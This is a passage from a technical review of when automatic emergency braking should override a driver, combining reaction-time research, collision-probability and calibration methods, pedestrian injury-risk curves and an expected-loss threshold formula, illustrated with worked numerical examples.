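All of these figures are reaction delays measured from the moment the hazard appears. Markkula and colleagues found that drivers in real emergencies respond instead to the growing urgency of the situation. They measured urgency by looming, which is the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead expands on the driver's retina, divided by the size of the image. Looming is roughly the inverse of time to collision, so 0.2 per second corresponds to 5 seconds and 0.5 per second to 2 seconds.

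In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after looming had already reached 0.2 per second. In 141 of them, the driver began braking within a second, and the average delay was 0.42 seconds. In another 122 events, the driver was already watching the road when looming reached that level, and the timing of braking varied far more. Twenty drivers braked before that point, 80 within a second after it and 22 later.

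These results suggest that 0.12 may be too low for the running example. The obstacle produces looming of 0.5 per second as soon as it appears, and a driver who reacted like those who looked up late would probably start braking within 0.75 seconds. But most of those drivers presumably already knew about the vehicle they were following, whereas the obstacle in the example is a complete surprise. They also increased their braking gradually, though faster in more urgent situations, so a driver could start braking promptly and still not stop in time. A designer who uses 0.12 is being pessimistic about the driver, so the machine will override her more often.

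Much of a distracted driver's delay comes before she starts to react. Suppose the obstacle appears 3.0 seconds before impact but she looks at her phone for another second. She then has 0.75 seconds left to react instead of 1.75, and h falls from 0.83 to 0.12 even if she reacts as quickly as anyone else once she looks up.

Urgency also predicted collisions better than delay did in the simulator experiment by Louw and colleagues. Drivers in heavy fog took over control after 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for those with a clear view, but they did not start avoiding the car ahead any later. Starting the avoiding manoeuvre late predicted a collision, while taking over slowly did not. In every collision, the driver began the manoeuvre only after inverse time to collision had passed about 0.3 per second, although some drivers who began equally late avoided a collision.

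The value of 0.3 is specific to the simulator scenario, where the car ahead was still slowing down, so the gap was about to close much faster than the speeds at that instant implied. In the running example, 0.3 corresponds to 3.3 seconds before impact, which leaves the driver about two seconds before she has to brake. A car whose software used 0.3 as a general deadline would treat many drivers as too late when they had plenty of time.

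### Models of the driver's response

Recent models reproduce this dependence on urgency by treating a reaction as a build-up of evidence. The driver brakes when enough evidence of danger has accumulated to reach a boundary. The standard equation is

dD = v dt + σ dW

where D is the evidence accumulated so far, v is the average rate at which it arrives, and σ dW is random noise. A fast-approaching obstacle increases v, so D reaches the boundary sooner. The noise makes reaction times differ even when the situation is the same.

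A simplified version without noise shows the effect of urgency. Suppose the driver adds up looming, 1/T, where T is the time to collision, starting when the obstacle appears at T = T₀. The total is then ln(T₀ ÷ T). If she brakes when the total reaches 0.5, a value invented for this example, her reaction time is T₀ × (1 − e^−0.5), or 39 per cent of T₀. She reacts after 1.18 seconds if the obstacle appears 3.0 seconds before impact, and after 0.79 seconds if it appears 2.0 seconds before. In the more urgent case the deadline is 0.75 seconds, so she misses it by 0.04 seconds. With a fixed reaction time of 1.18 seconds, she would miss it by 0.43 seconds.

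*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. In several comparisons, these models described the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on the evidence at a single moment, but they did not consistently outperform other kinds of model. Most publications that estimated the models' parameters pooled all their participants, and most did not test their models on new data. An accumulation model may therefore describe drivers in general quite well but estimate h poorly for one driver in an unfamiliar situation.

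Drivers may be accumulating surprise rather than looming, as the simulated driver does in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025). Surprise here means the extent to which events violate the driver's expectations. Real traffic conflicts often have no clear starting moment from which to measure a reaction, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes, and the onset of surprise can serve as one. The NIEON model uses the same idea to represent an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. That driver is a useful benchmark, but the people who most need an override fall short of it. The 2025 model accumulates surprise without random noise, so a designer who wants to calculate h from it must get the spread in reaction times from another source.

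### Assuming the worst or estimating the odds

A designer could avoid all this by assuming a very slow driver. AASHTO (1994), the association of American state highway officials, similarly recommends designing sight distances for a reaction time long enough to include nearly all drivers. This caution requires a longer clear view on a road, but in an automatic braking system it causes unneeded overrides. If the designer assumed a reaction time of 3.5 seconds, h would be zero even when the obstacle appeared 3.0 seconds before impact, and the collision probability q would equal the threat probability p. With the illustrative distribution, h is 0.83 in the same case and q is only 17 per cent of p.

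*Design of Driver-Assist Systems Under Probabilistic Safety Specifications Near Stop Signs* (Forghani, McNew and colleagues, 2015) compares worst-case and probabilistic designs for a car following another towards a stop sign. The probabilistic system brakes at the last moment when full braking would still avoid a collision with a chosen probability. The worst-case system allows for the most extreme behaviour of the car ahead in 125 recorded approaches. In a simulated approach, the worst-case system took control first, followed by the probabilistic system with a required probability of 98 per cent, and then the one with 80 per cent.

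That comparison concerns uncertainty about the driver ahead. Forghani and colleagues provide some evidence on uncertainty about the operator, using a version of the system that only warns. They measured how long one middle-aged man took to respond to 104 warnings, then chose a delay that covered a certain share of his responses and timed the warnings as if every response took that long. The target was to avoid collisions in 70 per cent of simulated approaches. With a delay that covered all his responses, the system avoided them in 92 per cent. With a delay that covered 83 per cent of his responses, it avoided them in 74 per cent. Planning for his slowest response had made the system warn earlier than the target required. A target of 70 per cent is far too low for a real car, and one man's reactions are weak evidence about other drivers, but planning for the slowest response would cause the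 same excess caution with any group that includes a few very slow responses.

Another reason the warnings avoided more collisions than intended is that the model assumed the driver would change nothing until he pressed the brake, but he had usually eased off the accelerator before that. In 98 per cent of the recorded responses, the car stayed at least as far back as the model predicted.

### Finding the point of no return

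Reachability analysis calculates which states (combinations of position, speed and direction) still allow a vehicle to avoid a collision. From the other states, no steering or braking can prevent one. *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that intervenes in the steering only as the car approaches those states.

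In the running example, if the car can only brake, the boundary lies 1.25 seconds before impact. A driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react can stop only if the obstacle appears at least 2.45 seconds before impact. If it appears between those two times, a machine that reacts almost instantly can prevent a collision that this driver cannot, so an override can make the most difference in that interval.

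Zhao and colleagues blend the driver's steering with the machine's according to two scores. One measures how far the car is from the states in which a collision is unavoidable. The other, called driver's insight, compares the driver's current steering and braking with the best available action. The machine takes a large share of the steering only when both scores are low. If either is high, its share stays close to a fixed minimum. In simulations with an insight score of 0.3, the system avoided the obstacle in 93.4 per cent of runs, compared with 83.7 and 89.2 per cent for two other methods. With a score of 0.7, all three methods avoided it in every run. When the researchers lengthened the simulated driver's response delay to 0.75 seconds, the car stopped following its original course and braked.

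Zhao and colleagues estimated the boundary from just over 300 recorded manoeuvres by only four drivers, which they expanded by data augmentation to 31 million samples. The added samples are variations on those manoeuvres and include no new drivers. The score for distance from an unavoidable collision depends only on the car's state, so it is the same whether the driver reacts quickly or slowly. Reachability analysis shows how late an operator can act, but the designer still needs reaction times to estimate whether the operator will act by then.

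### Reading a driver who does nothing

Zhao and colleagues' insight score falls when the driver keeps heading towards an obstacle, even though she may have seen it and be about to steer round it. Billings raised this difficulty of distinguishing a decision to do nothing from a failure to act. Driver monitoring, usually with an eye-tracking camera and sensors on the pedals and steering wheel, can indicate which is more likely.

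Suppose 100 drivers approach the same obstacle, 70 attentive and 30 distracted. Attentive drivers prevent the collision 90 per cent of the time and distracted ones 10 per cent, so h, the probability that the driver prevents the collision, averages 0.66 across the group. A little later, 28 of the attentive drivers have braked. The 72 who have not are 42 attentive and 30 distracted drivers, and their average h is 0.57, so the fact that a driver has not braked is only weak evidence that he or she needs help. Suppose a camera then classifies 24 of the 30 distracted drivers and 2 of the 42 attentive ones as looking away. The average h is 0.16 for those 26 drivers and 0.80 for the other 46. With these invented figures, the camera separates most of the distracted drivers from most of the attentive ones who have not yet braked.

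Monitoring is less clear-cut in practice, because a driver can look at the road without noticing a danger. In the recordings that Markkula and colleagues studied, 22 of the 122 drivers whose eyes were already on the road braked more than a second after looming reached 0.2 per second. An attentive driver can also choose badly. Lowe and Guvenç cite a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 that attributed 41 per cent of driver-related causes to recognition errors, such as inattention, and 33 per cent to decision errors, such as misjudging a gap. An eye camera might detect many of the recognition errors, but it would classify many of the drivers who made decision errors as attentive.

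Hand and foot movements are also ambiguous. Louw and colleagues found that drivers often touched the steering wheel or pressed the brake pedal without starting to avoid the car ahead. To find when avoidance began, the researchers had to identify a clear manoeuvre in the recording and work backwards, which a car cannot do during an emergency. If the car counts every touch as a response, it will overestimate h, but if it waits for firm braking, it will miss a driver who has begun to respond by lifting her foot from the accelerator. *Driver Response Time to Cyclist Path Intrusions* counts lifting the foot as a response, along with braking and swerving.

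The value of h for a driver who has not reacted also depends on how long she has had to react. Suppose the car in the running example is 40 metres from the obstacle and the driver has not reacted. If the obstacle has only just appeared, h is 0.12. If it appeared a second ago and she has been watching the road, part of her reaction time has already passed. By then 32 per cent of drivers would have reacted, and about three-quarters of the rest will react within the next 0.75 seconds, so h is 0.74. If she still has not reacted half a second later, h drops to 0.40. But if she has been looking at her phone all along, her reaction has not begun, and at 40 metres h is at most 0.12 even if she looks up at that instant. At that distance the car's speed is the same whether she has been watching the road or her phone, so the car needs a record of where she has been looking to choose between 0.74 and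 0.12.

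## Estimating how likely and how severe the collision would be

The values of h in the running example assume that the obstacle is real and that the car will hit it if nobody acts. The car's computer can't assume either, because its sensors sometimes report objects that aren't there and real objects may move out of the way. The threat probability, p, has to account for both possibilities. The computer also needs an estimate of severity.

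### Predicting where everything will be

The computer first detects the objects around the car and estimates each one's position, speed and direction. These estimates contain errors, so it keeps a range of possible values for each object. It then uses these values to predict the paths each object might take, allowing for changes in movement, such as a cyclist swerving around a pothole. The threat probability is the share of these predicted futures in which the car and the object collide.

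*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) expresses this share as an integral over all the paths that end in contact, which nobody can calculate exactly. Monte Carlo sampling, a common approximation, draws futures at random and counts the collisions. If the car hits the cyclist in 120 of 1,000 futures, p is about 0.12. Random sampling can shift that estimate by about 0.02 either way, or by about 0.06 with only 100 futures. More futures make the estimate steadier but take longer to compute, and the car may have only two seconds.

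The count has to cover the whole prediction period. Suppose the car and the cyclist overlap in 60 of the 1,000 futures at 1.8 seconds, in 90 at 2.0 seconds and in 70 at 2.2 seconds. The highest count, 90, leaves out futures in which they overlap only at another time, and the sum, 220, counts many futures more than once. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines the risk as the probability of a collision at any time in the period. In this example, the car and the cyclist overlap at least once in 120 of the futures, so the risk is 0.12.

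Shortcuts in geometry can also distort p. Many methods draw a circle round each vehicle because circles are easy to test for overlap. The circle round a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a diameter of about 4.8 metres, so two cars passing with 1.5 metres between them would count as colliding. Weiss and Behl keep the rectangular outline. They calculate the probability of overlap at each instant, P, convert it to a rate, P ÷ (1 − P), and combine the rates over time:

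p = 1 − e^(−∫ P ÷ (1 − P) dt)

In 446 simulated overtaking manoeuvres in motor racing, this method's average error was 77 per cent lower than that of five existing methods, and it ran 1,000 times a second. But it treats a probability as a rate per second, which makes its estimate inaccurate when contact would be brief. If P is 0.5 for half a second and zero otherwise, the formula gives 0.39, although the true probability is at least 0.5. Racing cars can run side by side for seconds, so this flaw may matter less in racing than when a pedestrian steps into the road.

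To estimate p for an override decision, the computer must assume that its own car carries on unchanged, but other people may still react. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) test their method on vehicles that do not respond to each other. If the computer made the same assumption about a pedestrian who would have jumped back, its estimate of p would be too high.

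### What a time-to-collision rule leaves out

A simpler system acts when the time to collision falls below a limit. *REACT* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on collision avoidance for self-driving cars, describes time to collision as the most common time-based measure because it is simple and fast. The calculation assumes that only one future is possible and that the detected object is real, so in the running example the result is 2.0 seconds whether the object is a parked car or a shadow.

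Predicting a range of futures does not always work better than predicting a single one. In *On Threshold Optimization for Aircraft Conflict Detection*, Chen, Jilkov and Li simulated two aircraft about 33 seconds from their closest approach. They compared a probability estimate with a geometric rule that extends the present paths in straight lines, like that of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. They adjusted both methods to raise a false alarm in about 7 per cent of near misses. In 10,000 runs on a collision course, the probabilistic method had detected 94 per cent of the threats by the time 24 seconds remained, compared with 87 per cent for the geometric rule. But with 20 seconds left, the probabilistic method had still not detected 45 threats, compared with one for the geometric rule.

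The ranking changed when the other aircraft intended to level off 27 seconds before the closest approach, which would have prevented the collision. The probabilistic method did not account for this and raised a false alarm in 32 per cent of runs. The geometric rule raised none, because it would not have alerted until 24 seconds remained. An elaborate calculation therefore estimates p poorly if it omits something the other party is likely to do, and a crude rule can do better because it acts later.

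### Why most detections of a rare threat are false

Suppose a true threat is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments. The car's detector reports 99 per cent of true threats and also reports a threat in 0.1 per cent of harmless moments. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reported threat is real:

p = (P(threat) × P(report if threat)) ÷ P(report)

If a real threat is present in one of every 10,000 moments, a detector that catches 99 per cent of threats will correctly report an average of 0.99 threats over those moments. If it also gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999 moments, it will report about 10 threats that do not exist. The probability p that a reported threat is real is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10), or about 0.09, so about ten in eleven reports are false.

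In the running example, the driver's h is 0.12 when the obstacle appears 40 metres away. If the car has only this one report, q is 0.09 × (1 − 0.12), or about 0.08. A computer that treated the report as certain would set q at 0.88, about eleven times the correct value.

Detecting every true threat would raise p only from 0.090 to 0.091. Reducing false reports from 1 in 1,000 harmless moments to 1 in 10,000 would raise p to 0.50. Using the original detector where threats are ten times as common, perhaps outside a school at closing time, would have the same effect. Whether a given sensor reading justifies braking can therefore depend on how common threats are on that street.

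A second sensor can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first report came from a camera, and a radar confirms 95 per cent of true threats but only 5 per cent of the camera's false reports. If the radar agrees with the camera, p rises from 0.09 to 0.65 and q to 0.57. But if whatever confuses the camera usually confuses the radar too, so that the radar confirms 80 per cent of the false reports, p rises only to about 0.11.

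These figures make the detector look more reliable than it would be in practice. At ten readings a second, 10,000 moments last less than 17 minutes, and few drivers face a true emergency that often. If the car braked at every report, ten false reports in that time would make it unusable. A practical system needs far fewer false reports per reading, or several consistent readings before it acts.

### Checking the stated probabilities

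A p of 0.09 is useful only if about 9 per cent of the situations with that value would end in a collision. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. To check it, engineers group situations by their stated probability and count how many in each group were true threats. To confirm a value of 0.09 to within 0.02, they need about 800 situations in that group.

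The estimate of p is hard to check because it describes what would happen if nobody acted, and somebody usually does. If a driver brakes for a parked car, the collision that would have confirmed the computer's prediction never happens. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation without the braking, but the result then depends on how well the simulation predicts everyone else's behaviour. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a record of the self-driving company's collisions and minor contacts, includes 29 simulated outcomes and 18 actual ones.

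Engineers need far more data to verify very low probabilities. If they observe no collisions in n independent situations, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true probability is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 situations without a collision. They can test parts of the calculation with less data. For example, if the computer calculates an area that a pedestrian has a 90 per cent chance of ending up in, they can check whether pedestrians end up in such areas about 90 per cent of the time. This test doesn't require any collisions, but engineers may learn little from it about the rare pedestrian who suddenly runs.

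Engineers often collect extra examples of dangerous situations to speed up testing, and this can spoil calibration. If half of the test situations were true threats, 99.9 per cent of the example detector's reports would be correct. On the road, only 9 per cent are correct, so p is 0.09. Engineers have to correct for this difference before they use the output as a probability.

Calibration across all roads can also hide large errors on particular ones. Suppose half of the reports with a stated p of 0.09 come from under bridges, where 1 per cent are real, and the other half come from open roads, where 17 per cent are real. The stated p matches the average, but the car brakes too readily under bridges and not readily enough on open roads. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a computer that gave every moment a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated in this example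 but could never pick out a threat.

### How injury depends on speed

Researchers estimate severity from injury risk curves, which relate the speed of an impact to the probability of a given injury. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. The risk of death was 10 per cent at 50 km/h, 50 per cent at 68 km/h and 90 per cent at 86 km/h. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, fits these figures closely:

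risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.124 × (v − 68)))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. The risk is 62 per cent at 72 km/h, the speed in the running example, and 2 per cent at half that speed. Serious injuries are common at much lower speeds, with a risk of 10 per cent at 24 km/h and 50 per cent at 49 km/h.

Because the curve is steep, the computer should estimate the injury in each predicted future before averaging. If half of the futures that end in a collision involve an impact at 30 km/h and half an impact at 70 km/h, the average risk of death is 29 per cent. Averaging the speeds first would give 50 km/h, where the risk on the curve is only 10 per cent. Tolksdorf and colleagues avoid this error by defining risk as expected severity, which is the sum of probability times severity over all the ways the vehicles could collide.

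The curve is less certain than its formula suggests. Crash databases overrepresent severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the crashes to match national figures. After weighting, 54 crashes with severe or critical injuries counted as about 5, so the results depend heavily on the weights. The sample also excludes children, whom a designer might most want to protect.

Taller vehicles do more harm to pedestrians at the same speed. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the risk of serious injury at 56 km/h as 52 per cent for a car of median height and 91 per cent for a pickup of median height. Deaths followed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. Designers can choose a risk curve that suits the height of their vehicle, but the risk also depends on the pedestrian's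 age, which they do not know.

### What the car hits

For people inside a vehicle, a better guide than impact speed is the vehicle's change in speed during the collision, usually written Δv. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes Δv as a widely used measure that takes account of mass. If two objects move together after the impact, then

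Δv of one object = closing speed × mass of the other ÷ combined mass

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 72 km/h hits something stationary. If it hits another car of the same mass, each car's speed changes by 36 km/h. If it hits a 15,000-kilogram truck, the car's speed changes by 65 km/h. A 75-kilogram pedestrian slows the car by only about 3 km/h, but the pedestrian's speed changes by 69 km/h, without the protection of a seat belt or crumple zone. A 5-kilogram box slows the car by about 0.25 km/h, so hitting it is nearly harmless unless it breaks the windscreen.

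A severity measure therefore has to specify whose injuries it covers. Huang and colleagues use a coefficient for the type of road user, such as 1.5 for a truck and 0.8 for a pedestrian, and multiply it by the other party's mass. The product is a reasonable measure of the danger to the car and its occupants, but a system that used it to measure total harm would brake less readily for a pedestrian than for a truck. A physical formula can't determine how much each person's injuries should count, because that is a moral question.

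Severity also depends on the direction of the impact. Tolksdorf and colleagues divide each vehicle into sections and give the greatest weight to collisions between one vehicle's front and the other's side. Their example estimates severity from kinetic energy. For a rear-end collision, it uses the difference between the squares of the two speeds, but the energy absorbed depends on the square of the difference between the speeds. For a car at 20 m/s hitting one at 15 m/s, their formula gives seven times the correct energy (175 instead of 25, before multiplying by the mass term). The two calculations agree for a stationary obstacle, so the error would not affect the running example.

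### Severity classes in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sorts severity into four classes instead of using a continuous curve. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard defines severity as an estimate of the extent of harm to one or more people, and harm as physical injury. A crash that wrecks both cars but hurts nobody therefore does not count as harmful.

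*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the wording for classes S1 to S3. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on perception errors in automated driving, calculates impact speeds for one type of collision with another vehicle.

| Class | Expected injuries | Impact speed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | Up to 5.3 m/s |
| S1 | Light and moderate | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening, survival probable | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s |
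| S3 | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | Above 10.3 m/s |

Severity class S1 starts at a 10 per cent chance of at least a minor injury, and S2 at a 10 per cent chance of a serious one. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a collision with a pedestrian reaches S2 at 24 km/h (6.7 m/s). All 47 outcomes in Waymo's record fell into S0 or S1, so they provide no direct check on estimates for more severe collisions.

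Before a car is built, designers combine the severity classes with how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it, a rough counterpart of h, to decide how rigorously to develop a component. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers this analysis, does not address a system's normal performance, so it excludes a camera that mistakes a shadow for a car while working as designed.

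The classes are also too coarse to measure the full benefit of an override. If the obstacle in the running example is another car and the table applies, slowing from 20 to 12 m/s leaves the collision in S3, although it removes 64 per cent of the car's kinetic energy.

### Harm removed by braking

A severe collision is a strong reason to override the driver only if the override would prevent it or make it less severe. The table shows what happens if full braking starts at different times before a predicted impact with a stationary pedestrian. The risks of serious injury come from a curve fitted to figures published by IIHS.

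| Full braking starts | Impact speed | Risk of death | Risk of serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72 km/h | 62% | 90% |
| 0.5 s before | 56 km/h | 18% | 66% |
| 0.8 s before | 43 km/h | 4% | 38% |
| 1.0 s before | 32 km/h | 1% | 18% |
| 1.25 s before or earlier | No impact | 0% | 0% |

Braking half a second before the predicted impact reduces the risk of death by 44 percentage points, even though the collision still happens. A designer who counted only prevented collisions would see no reason to brake in the last 1.25 seconds. The benefit also depends on which injuries the designer counts. Braking 0.8 seconds before impact removes more than nine-tenths of the risk of death but less than three-fifths of the risk of serious injury.

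The harm that automatic braking prevents also depends on what the driver would have done without it. In the running example, the median driver brakes 0.8 seconds before the predicted impact, which reduces the risk of death from 62 per cent at full speed to 4 per cent. Immediate automatic braking would remove only that remaining 4 per cent. Averaged over the distribution of reaction times, including the 10 per cent of drivers who do not brake before impact, the risk is about 16 per cent. Multiplying the 88 per cent of drivers who fail to prevent the collision by the full-speed risk would give 55 per cent, more than three times too high.

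That 16 per cent applies if the pedestrian is really there. When p is 0.09, the risk of a death if the driver keeps control is about 1.4 per cent. Immediate braking would remove nearly all of that risk, provided the brakes respond as assumed.

Data from real crashes do not separate these benefits well. Monfort and Mueller cite a study in which vehicles with AEB for pedestrians had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes and a 30 per cent lower injury rate. Because the two figures are so close, most of the measured benefit seems to come from avoiding crashes. But a pedestrian who breaks an arm instead of dying still counts as injured, so the injury rate does not reflect much of the benefit of late braking.

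### When the car misidentifies an object

The type of object affects both estimates. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) relates severity to an object's size and rigidity and to whether it is a vulnerable road user. It also notes that pedestrians are harder to predict than many other objects because they change speed and direction quickly. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag will therefore predict the wrong path and underestimate the harm a collision would cause.

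Suppose the computer gives an object an 80 per cent chance of being a bag and a 20 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. If it is a bag, the car has a 50 per cent chance of hitting it, which would cause no harm. If it is a pedestrian, the chance of a collision is 30 per cent, because the pedestrian is walking out of the lane, and an impact at 72 km/h would be fatal 62 per cent of the time. The risk of death if nobody acts is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.62, or 3.7 per cent, but a computer that kept only the more likely label would estimate it as zero.

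Averaging the probability and the severity separately also gives the wrong answer. The average chance of contact is 46 per cent and the average risk of death on contact appears to be 12.4 per cent (0.2 × 0.62), which multiply to 5.7 per cent. This is too high because the car is more likely to hit the object if it is a bag, and hitting a bag is harmless. The computer has to calculate probability and severity together for each possible identity and then add the results.

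Detecting an obstacle that isn't there is especially troublesome when the threshold falls as severity rises. If the computer mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, it predicts a fatal collision that cannot happen. This error raises the estimated collision probability, q, and lowers the threshold that q must exceed. Both changes make the car more likely to brake unnecessarily.

The label "pedestrian" is less reliable on roads where pedestrians are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 objects that a car detects in its lane on a motorway is a pedestrian. If the car's computer correctly labels 95 per cent of pedestrians and wrongly applies that label to 2 per cent of everything else, only about a third of the objects it labels as pedestrians are pedestrians. Engineers therefore have to check calibration separately for each label and type of road before they let the label change the threshold.

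## Calculating the threshold for each level of severity

A designer turns the estimates of probability and severity into a decision by comparing the expected loss if the driver keeps control with the expected loss if the car brakes. The comparison also requires L, the loss from the collision; e, the share of that loss that an override removes; and c, the loss from an unneeded override. L and c can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

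If the driver keeps control, a collision with loss L happens with probability q:

expected loss without an override = q × L

If the machine overrides her, there are two possibilities. Either a collision was coming and only part of its loss remains, or no collision was coming and the override costs c:

expected loss with an override = q × (1 − e) × L + (1 − q) × c

The machine should act when the expected loss is lower with an override than without one, which simplifies to

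q > c ÷ (c + eL)

The right-hand side is the threshold. The formula assumes that the machine must decide now, but a system can sometimes wait and collect more information before deciding, as Lefèvre, Bajcsy and Laugier propose in *Probabilistic Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule that a program classifying uncertain cases should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derive the same threshold for collision alarms, but assume that a correct alarm removes the whole loss, so that e is 1. They suggest that a designer might count an unnoticed collision as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which would make the threshold 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09.

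### A worked example

Let c be 1, so that L is the number of unneeded overrides as bad as one collision. Immediate braking in the running example should stop the car, but an e of 0.8 allows for a slippery road or slow brakes. The values of L are invented, and choosing real ones is partly a moral question.

| Object ahead | L | Threshold | Harmless situations per collision at the threshold | Decision when q is 0.08 |
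|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light debris | 10 | 0.11 | 8 | Driver keeps control |
| Parked car | 100 | 0.012 | 80 | Car brakes |
| Person | 1,000 | 0.0012 | 800 | Car brakes |

In the running example, q after a single camera report is 0.09 × 0.88, or about 0.08. At that value, the car brakes for a person but leaves the driver in control for light debris. For the person, the expected loss is 80 if the driver keeps control and 17 if the car brakes. For the debris, the losses are 0.8 and 1.1.

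The fourth column shows how much unneeded braking each threshold allows. Among situations exactly at the threshold for a person, about 800 are harmless for each one that would end in a collision. A designer who finds that number unacceptable has probably set c too low.

L should be the average loss in collisions under the driver's control, which is often less than the loss at full speed because many drivers brake before impact. In the running example, 88 per cent of drivers would hit a real pedestrian, and the average risk of death in those collisions is about 18 per cent, compared with 62 per cent at full speed. If L is 1,000 for a full-speed impact and loss is proportional to the risk of death, L falls to about 290 and the threshold rises to 0.004, so the car should still brake at a probability of 0.08.

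The formula also counts c only when no collision was coming, but a driver following too closely can rear-end a car whether it brakes for a real obstacle or a shadow. If all of c applied to every override, the threshold would be c ÷ eL. For light debris it would rise from 0.11 to 0.125, and for a person it would hardly change. The difference matters most for trivial collisions. With an L of 1, the machine could brake above a probability of 0.56 under the original formula, but never under the stricter one.

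### When greater severity does not lower the threshold

The threshold depends only on the ratio of eL to c, so it stays the same if both rise tenfold. Suppose the parked car in the table is on a fast road with traffic close behind, and needless hard braking has a 9 per cent chance of causing a rear-end crash with a loss of 100. This adds 9 to c, raising it from 1 to 10. The threshold is then 10 ÷ (10 + 80), or 0.11, the same as for light debris with nobody behind. At a q of 0.08, the computer should now leave the driver in control if the obstacle is the parked car. It should still brake for a person, because that threshold rises only to 0.012. A rear-facing radar would let the computer use the higher c only when another vehicle is close behind.

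Higher speed raises both L and c. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a pedestrian's risk of death is 2 per cent at 36 km/h and 62 per cent at 72 km/h, about thirty times as high. If L is proportional to that risk and c rises tenfold between the two speeds, the threshold at 72 km/h is about a third of the threshold at 36 km/h. If c rises fiftyfold, the threshold is higher at 72 km/h despite the greater risk of death.

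The threshold also rises when e is small. If the car detects the parked car so late that braking removes only 5 per cent of the loss, e is 0.05 and the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 0.17.

Doctors weigh the benefit and harm of treatment in the same way. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which compares the expected outcomes of treating and not treating a patient who may have a disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with eL and H with c gives the formula for an override. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action.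 But they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Lung cancer is also lethal, so the difference comes from the harm the treatment does.

### The cost to the driver's autonomy

Even when nobody crashes, an unneeded override takes control from a driver who was doing nothing wrong. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, count this as a loss of autonomy for the driver. They hold that the machine may override the driver only if the expected gain in safety justifies that loss.

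Goodrich and Boer's example is a system that keeps a car from drifting out of its lane. Their penalty for intervening grows with the square of the time left before the car crosses the line, because early interventions are more often unneeded and help less. They multiply this penalty by the probability of a false alarm, which also grows with that time. They score safety and autonomy on separate scales and compare them using an extra weight that can vary with the driver's preferences. That weight is part of c in the override formula.

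Goodrich and Boer also compare the machine's possible actions with one another, and reject any action if an alternative is safer and interferes less. A similar comparison can raise the threshold for full braking. Suppose partial braking removes 40 per cent of the loss and does 0.2 units of harm when unneeded. For light debris, its threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 4), or 0.048, so partial braking is better than doing nothing when q is 0.08. Full braking is better than partial braking only if the extra loss it removes outweighs the extra harm it does, which requires q to be above 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4), or 0.17, compared with 0.11 when full braking was the only option.

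The simplified system in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) increases its braking in steps based on time to collision instead of probability. It brakes moderately below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6 seconds. These limits don't depend on what the car is about to hit, so the system would brake the same way for debris as for a person.

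### How errors in the estimates change the decision

All the inputs are rough, so a designer needs to know which errors would change the decision. Doubling L has the same effect on the threshold as halving c. In this example, an error in p changes the decision in the same cases as an error of the same size in L.

| Correct values compared with the estimates | Light debris | Parked car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
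| p or L two or ten times as high, or c a half or a tenth | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Estimates correct | Do not brake | Brake | Brake |
| p or L half as high, or c twice as high | Do not brake | Brake | Brake |
| p or L a tenth as high, or c ten times as high | Do not brake | Do not brake | Brake |

The decision about debris is the least secure, because it would change if L were only 1.4 times as high. The decision about the parked car would change if L were about a seventh as high, and the decision about the person if L were about a seventieth as high. No single tenfold error changes the decision to brake for a person, but two together can. If p is a tenth of its estimate and c is ten times its estimate, q is 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.012, so the car should not brake.

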